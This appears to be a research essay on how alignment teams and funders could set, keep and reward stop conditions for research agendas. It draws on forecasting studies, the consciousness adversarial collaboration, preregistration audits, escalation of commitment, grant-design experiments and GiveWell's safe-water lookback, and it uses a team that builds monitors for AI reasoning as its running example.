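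A team can test whether it is sincere in making an excuse by asking whether it would accept the same excuse from a rival. Tetlock's experts mostly failed this test. According to Collins, they often called their own forecasts near misses, but almost none argued that rivals deserved the same allowance. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments brought the hedgehogs' scores level with the foxes'.

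The timing defence is probably the most tempting, because researchers can always say that a successor to language models is a few years further off. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs likewise objected that his questions covered too short a period to reveal the trends they had identified. Collins answers that the hedgehogs disagreed about the trends, so only a few of them could be right. Similarly, people who expect brain-like AI, hybrids of neural networks and symbolic logic, or something nobody has named can't all have picked the right agenda to prepare for the successor, even if they are all right that language models will be overtaken.

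People with vague commitments don't need to defend inaction, because they can deny that the conditions were met. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. Distant deadlines also protect people from being proved wrong. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, people who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when embarrassing feedback is far away. This is a reason to include some signs that can be checked within a year or two, even if they are weaker evidence about transformative AI.

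### Whether specialists were asked the wrong questions

The economist John Cochrane replied to Gardner and Tetlock that their scoring misses what specialists are good at. Few economists can say whether unemployment will fall next quarter, but many can predict at least the direction of the effects of a minimum wage or a tariff. Cochrane thinks that a hedgehog's attachment to a few simple principles helps with such questions. His main example is Milton Friedman's 1968 prediction that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down.

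If Cochrane is right, an alignment team should ask outsiders how likely a lab is to release, by 2028, a model that reasons in vectors. Specialists in monitoring have no obvious advantage in predicting that, though they may be the best people to judge what monitors would miss in such a model.

In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs*, the economist Robin Hanson answers that conditional forecasts can be scored by grading only those whose conditions come true. If one condition in five comes true, for example, a study needs five times as many questions to get the same number of scored answers. Hanson finds it disappointing, and a bit suspicious, that neither Cochrane nor another specialist in the debate offered to take part in such a study.

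Cochrane's point does little to weaken the updating result, because a person can make good conditional forecasts and still ignore what they imply. Tetlock's experts had given the conditional probabilities themselves.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have come closer than most researchers to publicly agreeing on what would count against their own theories. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain.

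Leading supporters of both theories met in 2018 to design experiments that could distinguish between the theories. Supporters of both helped write the published protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). They fixed in advance their predictions, the pass or fail criteria, and how each outcome would be interpreted. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

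*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 256 people saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways, one of which used electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients.

Workspace theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appears and another when it disappears. The researchers found the first burst but not the second, and none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the full pattern. The prefrontal cortex also carried information about an image's category, such as face or object, but not about which particular face or object. Integrated information theory did better on timing, since activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the image. But it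 also predicts that regions there stay synchronised for as long as a person sees something, and the researchers found only brief synchrony.

Supporters of both theories had explanations for the failed predictions. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that Melanie Boly, who supports integrated information theory, thought the missing synchrony might be due to limited sampling. Stanislas Dehaene, the chief architect of workspace theory, suspected that there was no second burst because people's minds had wandered from the image before it vanished. In Tetlock's terms, Boly was suggesting that the test was flawed, and Dehaene was suggesting that something else had intervened.

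Boly had a point, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for the synchrony prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Dehaene's explanation is harder to assess. Ferrante and colleagues detected responses elsewhere in the brain when images disappeared, and strong prefrontal responses when the same images appeared. So their equipment could have picked up a second burst, but that doesn't show where people's attention was.

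The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who advised the project, had predicted this. He warned its leaders that adversaries don't change their minds, and that when they meet an inconvenient result "their IQ leaps 15 points". Two years after the results came out, Hakwan Lau, a critic of the project who has his own theory, told Zimmer (2025) that he didn't get the impression the challenges had "done anything to the theories". *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace supporters have since published their own reading of the data.

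Nobody broke a promise, because the agreement specified what would challenge each theory but not how its supporters would respond. Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and instead invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. In the terms used for alignment agendas, the project had clear assumptions, signs and thresholds but no promised action, and its judge chose not to rule.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch kept a different commitment on the same evening in 2023 that the project announced its results. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that science would locate the brain activity behind consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded on stage and handed over a bottle of Madeira, according to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025). The bet had a deadline, an opponent who wanted to collect, and a stake Koch could easily afford, and honouring it didn't require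 him to give up any research.

Some researchers deliberately leave the criteria open. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together psychologists who disagreed about whether political views predict how readily people update their beliefs. They set no minimum effect that would count, because any cut-off seemed arbitrary, and agreed to interpret the results together. After testing 6,181 people, they found very small effects and jointly concluded that broad claims about a strong link were probably unwarranted. The open criterion didn't prevent agreement in this case, but people with opposing views were interpreting the results together, whereas an alignment team that interprets its own open criterion does so without opponents.

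### Plans that nobody checks

Preregistration gives a more ordinary measure of how well scientists keep to their plans. Before collecting data, researchers publish a dated statement of what they will test and how. Claesen, Gomes, Tuerlinckx and Vanpaemel (2021) examined articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Of the 27 preregistered studies, only two followed their plans exactly, and only one of the others disclosed every departure.

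Medicine, where the stakes are higher, has a similar problem. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed reporting standards, with the outcomes the researchers had publicly specified beforehand. On average, a trial's report correctly reported 76% of its main outcomes and added about five outcomes without declaring them as new. Goldacre's team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and the errors often stood even after the team had pointed them out.

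Departures can be harmless. In the consciousness experiment, Ferrante and colleagues relaxed a requirement about which electrodes to include, because so few were in the right place. They disclosed the change and reported that the stricter version gave similar results. Readers can judge a departure only if they are told about it. An alignment team could do the same by publishing what the original condition would have required alongside what the team did.

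### Careers and failing projects

Following a preregistered plan is easier than leaving a research agenda, because leaving means admitting that an earlier choice no longer looks good. Psychologists call it "escalation of commitment" when people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in.

The classic demonstration is Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, in which business students acted as company executives. Some chose which of two divisions would get research money, and others inherited someone else's choice. All then learned how the division had done and decided how much of a further $20 million to give it. When it had done badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million.

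Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) looked for the same effect in 132 Californian banks over nine years. When senior managers left, banks tended to set aside more money for bad loans and write more of them off, which suggests that newcomers were more willing to recognise their predecessors' mistakes. This is only a correlation, and a bank might also replace its managers because it is about to clean up its accounts. But the finding fits the experiments in which bringing in a new decision-maker was the most effective way to get a failing product withdrawn.

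Alignment researchers have stronger reasons to stay than Staw's students did. A person who has spent six years learning to interpret attention heads would be a beginner in agent foundations, and their reputation, grants and students are all tied to the old method. These losses fall on the researcher, and the field shares only some of them. In the running example, the switching cost was 1 unit. If the team's leader personally loses another 2 units by leaving, the leader's switch point falls from 0.31 to (5 − 3)/13, or about 0.15. At 0.28, the field would gain if the team moved, but the leader would rather stay, even if they read the evidence without bias.

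Melloni, who helped to lead the consciousness project, told Zimmer, "We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas." In a reply to Gardner and Tetlock, Hanson argues that universities reward academics much more for mastering difficult tools than for accurate forecasts. He adds that managers need coalitions to start large projects and don't want a record showing that respected people had doubts, because people often look for scapegoats after a failure. Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would take part. Researchers who publicly commit to a stop condition give up that protection, though studies of scientists who admitted being wrong suggest that they overestimate the damage to their reputation.

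Hiring and resignations can hide a team's loss of confidence in its agenda. Teams recruit people who believe in the agenda, and those who stop believing tend to leave. Suppose that after some bad news the six members of a team put the probability of continuity at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90%, an average of 50%. If the two whose estimates are below the switch point resign, the average rises to 62.5%, although nobody who stayed has changed their mind. The team will probably then hire two more believers. An annual survey of the team's beliefs should therefore include the people who left that year.

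Pooling forecasts would help less than it did in Tetlock's study. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors went in different directions. When a team shares one big idea, its members' errors are more likely to go in the same direction.

The last obstacle is that usually nobody is responsible for checking whether researchers keep their commitments. The consciousness project had a neutral team with funding and a mandate. Goldacre's group appointed itself, and journals could ignore it. If a small alignment team misses its review date, its own members are the most likely to notice and have the least to gain from mentioning it.

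### Commitments that their makers can rewrite

A team that publishes its own stop condition can also revise it. AI companies' safety policies are an example, although they cover when to build or release a model rather than which research to pursue. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against some insiders. In February 2026 it replaced the promise to pause with less binding commitments, arguing that pausing would not make the world safer if less careful developers continued. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

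These companies published their revisions, and some of their reasons may be good. But the original promises were most valuable for situations where they would be hard to keep, which is also when a company has the most reason to revise them.

A commitment that its maker can rewrite still has some force, because rewriting it in public is embarrassing. In the running example, at 0.28, staying is worth 3.52 units and switching is worth 1.88 to the leader, who bears the extra private loss. The leader will therefore keep the condition only if the embarrassment of rewriting it outweighs the difference of 1.64 units. An obscure team whose condition few people have read won't face nearly that much embarrassment.

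An easy partial fix is for the team to agree that any amendment takes effect only after the next round of tests, so that it can't change the threshold for a score it has already seen. The team could still amend the rule if it anticipated the trend, but it would have to do so six months early, before it knew that it needed to.

### When it is right not to act

Researchers sometimes have a good reason to ignore a condition they set in advance. A prediction always depends on assumptions about the equipment, the tasks and the people as well as on the theory, so when it fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong instead of the theory. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* makes this point about the consciousness experiment, where the tested predictions were fairly peripheral to both theories and needed many extra assumptions.

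How much a failure should count depends on how sure people were of those assumptions. Suppose the monitoring team is 70% confident in continuity and thinks there is a 60% chance that its test tasks are hard enough to force models to write out their reasoning. If both are true, monitors are certain to pass the test, and if either is false, they fail half the time. After a failure, the probability of continuity is

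(0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.48,

which is above the switch point, so the team should stay and write harder tasks. If it had been 95% sure of the tasks, the same failure would have taken it down to 0.10, and it should leave. "The tasks were too easy" is a good reason in one case and a poor excuse in the other. Outsiders can tell which only if the team wrote down its confidence in the tasks before the test.

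The neuroscientist Anil Seth, writing in Nautilus, doubts that it is bad if a theory's main supporters never change their minds, since science benefits from a diversity of ideas. He repeats Kahneman's view that such tests are valuable because everyone else might change their minds. This is a fair defence of stubborn individuals in a large field, but a weaker one in alignment, where a few hundred people do most of the work and time may be short. It also depends on students and funders changing direction when the leaders don't.

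New evidence can also make an old condition a bad one, as when researchers found that developers might be able to train models to stay monitorable. People who take lists of possible futures seriously can also overreact to them. In one of Tetlock's exercises, experts judged whether Canada would break up, first as a simple question and then as many detailed scenarios. The probabilities they gave the detailed scenarios should have added up to 100%, but Collins reports that the totals averaged 158%, and 209% for the foxes. After the foxes adjusted their numbers to total 100%, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. An open-minded team that has listed eight ways for the current paradigm to end could easily make the same mistake, so it should add up its probabilities before it gives up an agenda because of them.

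## How funders could reward researchers who keep them

A grant tied to one agenda penalises researchers who abandon it. If a funder promises a team three years of salaries to build monitors and the team stops after 18 months, the researchers may have to return the rest of the money and apply again as beginners in another subject. An unconditional grant removes that penalty but gives the team no reason to check whether its monitors still work.

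A payment of the right size to people who stop can correct this. In the running example, the leader of the monitoring team personally loses 2 units by leaving, on top of the team's switching cost. If the funder guarantees the leader something worth *T* units for stopping, the leader's switch point becomes (2 + *T*)/13. With no payment it is 0.15, so the leader stays much too long. When *T* is 2, it is 0.31, the same as the field's. When *T* is 4, it is 0.46, and the leader would leave an agenda that the field would be better off keeping. The payment should therefore equal what people personally lose by stopping.

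### Cushioning failure

The best experimental evidence on payments like this comes from *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), which randomly assigned 293 people to five pay schemes and had each of them run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the "previous manager" recommended a decent strategy in the business district. The most profitable location was a school, but it needed a different recipe and price, so people who looked for a better strategy risked losing money at first.

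| Pay scheme | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | People at the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but dismissal after period 10 if profits were low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a payment to anyone dismissed | 59% | 65% |

The threat of dismissal removed most of the benefit of the third scheme, and the payment, or "golden parachute", restored some of it. But the last column leaves out the people who were dismissed. When Ederer and Manso included them, using every participant's location after period 10, the improvement from the parachute could easily have been chance. The parachute's effect on exploration in the first ten periods, also measured across everyone, was only just statistically significant. Researchers have since registered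 a replication in Shanghai that includes all five schemes.

People could avoid dismissal by staying in the business district without exploring. A funder that renews grants based on how many papers a team publishes creates the same incentive not to explore, because a team can usually publish more by using methods it already knows.

The parachute was worth 250 francs, or $2.50. Someone making a typical 100 francs a period would have earned 500 by staying on, so failing on purpose didn't pay. The dismissal rate was 27% with the parachute and 18% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The main limitation for alignment is that the participants had inherited their starting strategy from someone else and had not spent years becoming experts in it.

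### Funding people instead of projects

A funder can also make it easier to change direction by supporting a scientist rather than a project. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied this approach at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity. The institute appoints biologists for about five years at a time, lets them move money between projects, and is lenient at the first review. It ended 15.5% of appointments at that review and 28% at the second, and scientists' recent achievements predicted the outcome only at the second. Scientists whose appointments end get two more years of funding while they look for other support. The usual grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), by contrast, pays for a defined project over three to five years.

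The researchers compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. After adjusting for earlier differences, they estimated that a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output by 39% and roughly doubled the number of papers among the most-cited 1%. Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their earlier papers. Their topics before and after appointment overlapped about 10% less than the prize winners' did. Their output exceeded the prize winners' only after four or five years, so a funder that judged the scheme after three years would have seen no gain in output.

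The Institute chose its investigators, and it may have picked people who were about to branch out anyway. They also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar. The bigger limitation for an alignment funder is that Azoulay and colleagues measured whether scientists started new work, not whether they stopped work that was failing. Funding people makes it easier for them to leave an agenda, but someone still has to look for evidence that they should.

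Manso's theory, which the study set out to test, also implies that a funder can encourage more exploration if it can commit not to drop someone after poor early results, even if dropping them would by then be the efficient choice. A funder would likewise have a reason to break a promise of transition money, because it gains little by paying a team that has already stopped. Researchers will therefore trust the offer only if the funder has already set the money aside.

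### Paying in stages

Staged grants take the opposite approach, with the funder releasing each instalment only after a "go/no-go" review. Drug development works this way, and it shows how much depends on who decides. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Small firms that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established firms to advance a candidate from phase 1 to phase 2, but their phase 2 results were much less promising and their drugs were less likely to reach phase 3 or win approval.

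Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable drug are more reluctant to drop a weak one than managers with several. The pattern was stronger among small firms with large cash reserves. Small firms differ from large ones in other ways too, but the finding about cash is some evidence against the view that alignment teams mainly need more security. If a team can spend the money on its current agenda, it may just continue that agenda for longer. Transition money should therefore go only to people who stop work on their current agenda. The review should be done by someone with other projects to care about, such as the funder, since a six-person team usually has none.

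### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders have paid people to argue against them. In 2022 GiveWell, which recommends charities, asked for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates. The next year Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar contest about AI and invited essays that would influence its views (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports the results.

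| | GiveWell | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Errors in its estimates | When transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be |
| Entries | 49 | 135 |
| Prizes for entrants | $99,500, with at least $500 for every entry | $225,000, shared by six entries |
| Prize for earlier work | $20,000 for a critique of its deworming estimate | $75,000 for the 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk |
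| Effect the funder expected or reported | One estimate would change by 5–10%, and probably no charity would join or leave its list | The judges' views did not move "a ton" |

Neither funder changed course much. One of GiveWell's two first prizes went to an essay arguing that GiveWell overrates programmes with uncertain evidence. A year later, *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* replied that GiveWell already mostly dealt with the problem by adjusting its inputs sceptically. GiveWell promised more checks and later admitted that it had been slow to add some of them. The deworming critique had a larger expected effect, a cut of 10–30% that would have influenced $2–8 million of funding, but it predated the contest.

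The contests may still have been worth their cost. GiveWell collected 100 separate suggestions, and Schukraft notes that a clearly argued essay can help a debate even if the judges reject its conclusion. A reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind, and how, but the judges do not appear to have answered publicly. If they had recorded their probabilities before and after reading the entries, everyone could see how much their views had changed for the $300,000 spent.

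These prizes also fail to reward a researcher who leaves an agenda because a published condition was met, since they go to outsiders who criticise a funder. A funder could instead offer an annual prize for the best public account of stopping an agenda.

### What an outside survey found

The other first prize in GiveWell's contest went to a critique of its estimate for Dispensers for Safe Water, a programme that puts chlorine dispensers beside rural water sources in Africa. This was the estimate that GiveWell expected to change by 5–10%. It had a much larger error, which outsiders were unlikely to find by reading the calculations.

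GiveWell had recommended a grant of about $65 million to the programme in January 2022. GiveWell's *Lookback* found that by the end of 2023 the charity running it, Evidence Action, was maintaining some 53,000 dispensers, slightly more than planned. But a separate study and Evidence Action's review in Kenya suggested that fewer people were using the dispensers than the charity's monitoring had shown. An independent survey in Uganda and Malawi then found about 2 million users, compared with the 5 million GiveWell had expected.

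Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* attributes the false figures mainly to a lack of independence. Evidence Action's own staff collected the data alongside the people running the programme, and volunteers who promoted the dispensers supplied the lists of households. Supervisors phoned 5–10% of the households again, but this only checked that staff had followed the procedure. An alignment team that builds its own monitors, writes the tests for them and grades the results lacks independence in much the same way.

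The charity applied a limit of $690 per year of healthy life saved. With the new data, the cost was $1,061 in Malawi and $618 in the part of Uganda where it decided to stay. It is leaving Malawi and nearly half of its Ugandan operation over 24 months, and GiveWell did not renew its support there. The 2022 grant budget appears to have included about $5.9 million for exit costs.

This case has most of the parts of a stop condition, including an outside judge, a numerical threshold, a funded exit and a published report. But nobody committed in 2022 to a level of use that would end the funding. GiveWell thinks it was right to make the original grant given what it knew, but that it should have paid for independent checks sooner. All the grants in its recent safe water portfolio include outside surveys. It has also publicly thanked Evidence Action for its openness and is considering another grant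 to the charity, for a pilot in Nigeria, which other grantees will notice more than the thanks.

### Credit for admitting error

Researchers may fear for their reputations even if their income is safe. The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own published findings, provided they took responsibility for the error. Rohrer and colleagues (2021) published the 13 resulting statements. They also surveyed 316 researchers from several fields, and 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, though few of them had said so publicly.

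The fear seems exaggerated. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 scientists to imagine that another team had failed to replicate either their own finding or a colleague's. The scientists expected others to judge them more harshly than they would judge a colleague, and they thought better of people who admitted the error than of people who didn't. But these were imaginary cases about single findings, and a scientist who admires a colleague's honesty might still hire someone else.

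A funder can help researchers who stop an agenda find their next job. It could state in its calls for proposals that it counts a published account of a stopped agenda as evidence of good judgment, and show that it means this by funding some of the researchers who write such accounts.

### What alignment funders ask now

Alignment funders ask applicants about parts of this problem. In the call for a machine-learning round that it later cancelled, ARIA asked how a team's scores would compare with general progress in AI. Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to support, asks applicants for the most likely causes and outcomes of failure. That question is useful, but applicants answer it while trying to make failure sound unlikely, and they don't have to name a result that would make them stop.

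Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by AISI, appears to publish terms that guarantee money to a team that stops because a condition it set in advance was met. Exit grants exist elsewhere in philanthropy. For example, when GiveWell abolished a category of recommended charities, Open Philanthropy gave one of them, a water programme, $100,000 to soften the loss. An alignment team would need to know that similar money was available when the team, rather than the funder as in that case, decided to end the work.

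### A clause for the monitoring team

The team already has a forecasting question about whether written reasoning still helps monitors, and a stop condition that, if met, requires four of its six researchers to move to other work. A funder could build on both with a clause like this.

1. **Sign.** This clause takes effect when the team's published stop condition requires the four researchers to move. Changes to that condition apply only after the next round of tests.
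2. **Judge.** A named evaluator runs the tests, and a named reviewer decides whether an exception applies. The funder pays both from a separate budget. Neither works on monitoring, and the team and the funder can replace them only by agreement.
3. **Transition money.** The four researchers keep their salaries and computing budget for twelve months or until the grant ends, whichever is later. They don't need to submit a new proposal. The funder deposits the money with a third party when the grant begins.
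4. **Report.** Within three months, the team publishes the test results, what the condition required, what the team did, and which of its tools are still useful. The funder releases the last quarter of the transition money when the report appears.
5. **Staying anyway.** If the four researchers don't move, they lose the transition money, and the funder stops paying for their work on monitoring after three months.
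6. **No sign.** If the grant ends without the sign, the team may apply for renewal with a new condition. If the funder declines, it pays six months of salaries.

The guarantee in the third part would be cheap. Suppose each researcher costs £150,000 a year. A three-year grant for six people then costs £2.7 million, and a year's support for four people costs £600,000. If the condition has a 25% chance of being met, as the stronger sign does in the running example, the expected cost of the guarantee is at most £150,000, or under 6% of the grant.

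A funder with many such grants would need a larger reserve than this suggests. Ten teams would make 2.5 claims on average, but at that sign's rates they would typically make one if the paradigm continues and six if it doesn't. If all ten relied on the same test, they could all claim at once, in the year when the funder most needed money for new agendas.

### How people could game it

The easiest way to game a commitment is to write a condition that will never be met, such as monitors catching no sabotage at all. Before signing, the funder could ask a dozen outside forecasters how likely the condition is to be met during the grant, and reject anything below 10% or above 50%. A condition unrelated to the research, such as the result of a coin toss, could still fall within that range, so the forecasters should also estimate how much more likely the condition is to be met if the agenda's main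 assumption has failed than if it holds. If the two probabilities are about the same, the clause would only pay researchers to change agendas at random.

A team might also want its condition to be met because stopping could pay better. Suppose a renewal would last 24 months and the team gives itself a probability *r* of getting one. Without the clause's sixth part, continuing is worth 24*r* months of salary and stopping is worth 12, so researchers who care only about salary would want the condition to be met whenever *r* is below one half. With six months guaranteed after a refusal, continuing is worth 24*r* + 6(1 − *r*) months, and they would want it met only when *r* is below one third. Wanting this does limited harm, because the judge runs the tests on sealed tasks and someone outside the team set the threshold. Relabelling is more likely, since four researchers could announce a move to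 network internals and go on building monitors under another name. The reviewer should therefore look at their work again after six months.

It is harder to stop teams from following fashion. If ten monitoring teams stop in the same month, most of them may choose whichever agenda is popular that year, where an extra person adds the least. The funder could ask each team at the start to name two agendas it might move to, then publish how many teams named each one. It might also pay for 18 months instead of 12 when someone moves to a neglected agenda that takes longer to learn, although a much larger bonus would tempt people to leave too early.

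The funder would be wrong to insist on approving the researcher's new agenda. Azoulay and colleagues recount how, in 1980, NIH reviewers unanimously advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in a proposal. Capecchi put nearly all of the grant-funded effort into that project, which led to a method for altering chosen genes in mice and a share of a Nobel Prize. This case shows that a unanimous panel can be wrong, though not that reviewers usually are.

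The clause offers little protection when the funder and the team share a mistake. For example, GiveWell and Evidence Action relied on the same monitoring data for years. An alignment funder that is confident the current paradigm will continue may approve conditions that a real paradigm change would not meet, and its outside forecasters may come from the same small community. Open Philanthropy's staff judged the essays that challenged their views, and Schukraft acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

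Funders could let someone who disagrees with the team about the future of AI write one of the conditions in each grant. Steven Byrnes could propose a sign for a team that studies language models, and Seth Herd could propose one for a team that expects brain-like AI. A second funder with different views could choose and pay the judge. The first funder could also publish a condition for itself, stating how much of its budget it would move, and by when, if several of its teams reported the same bad news.
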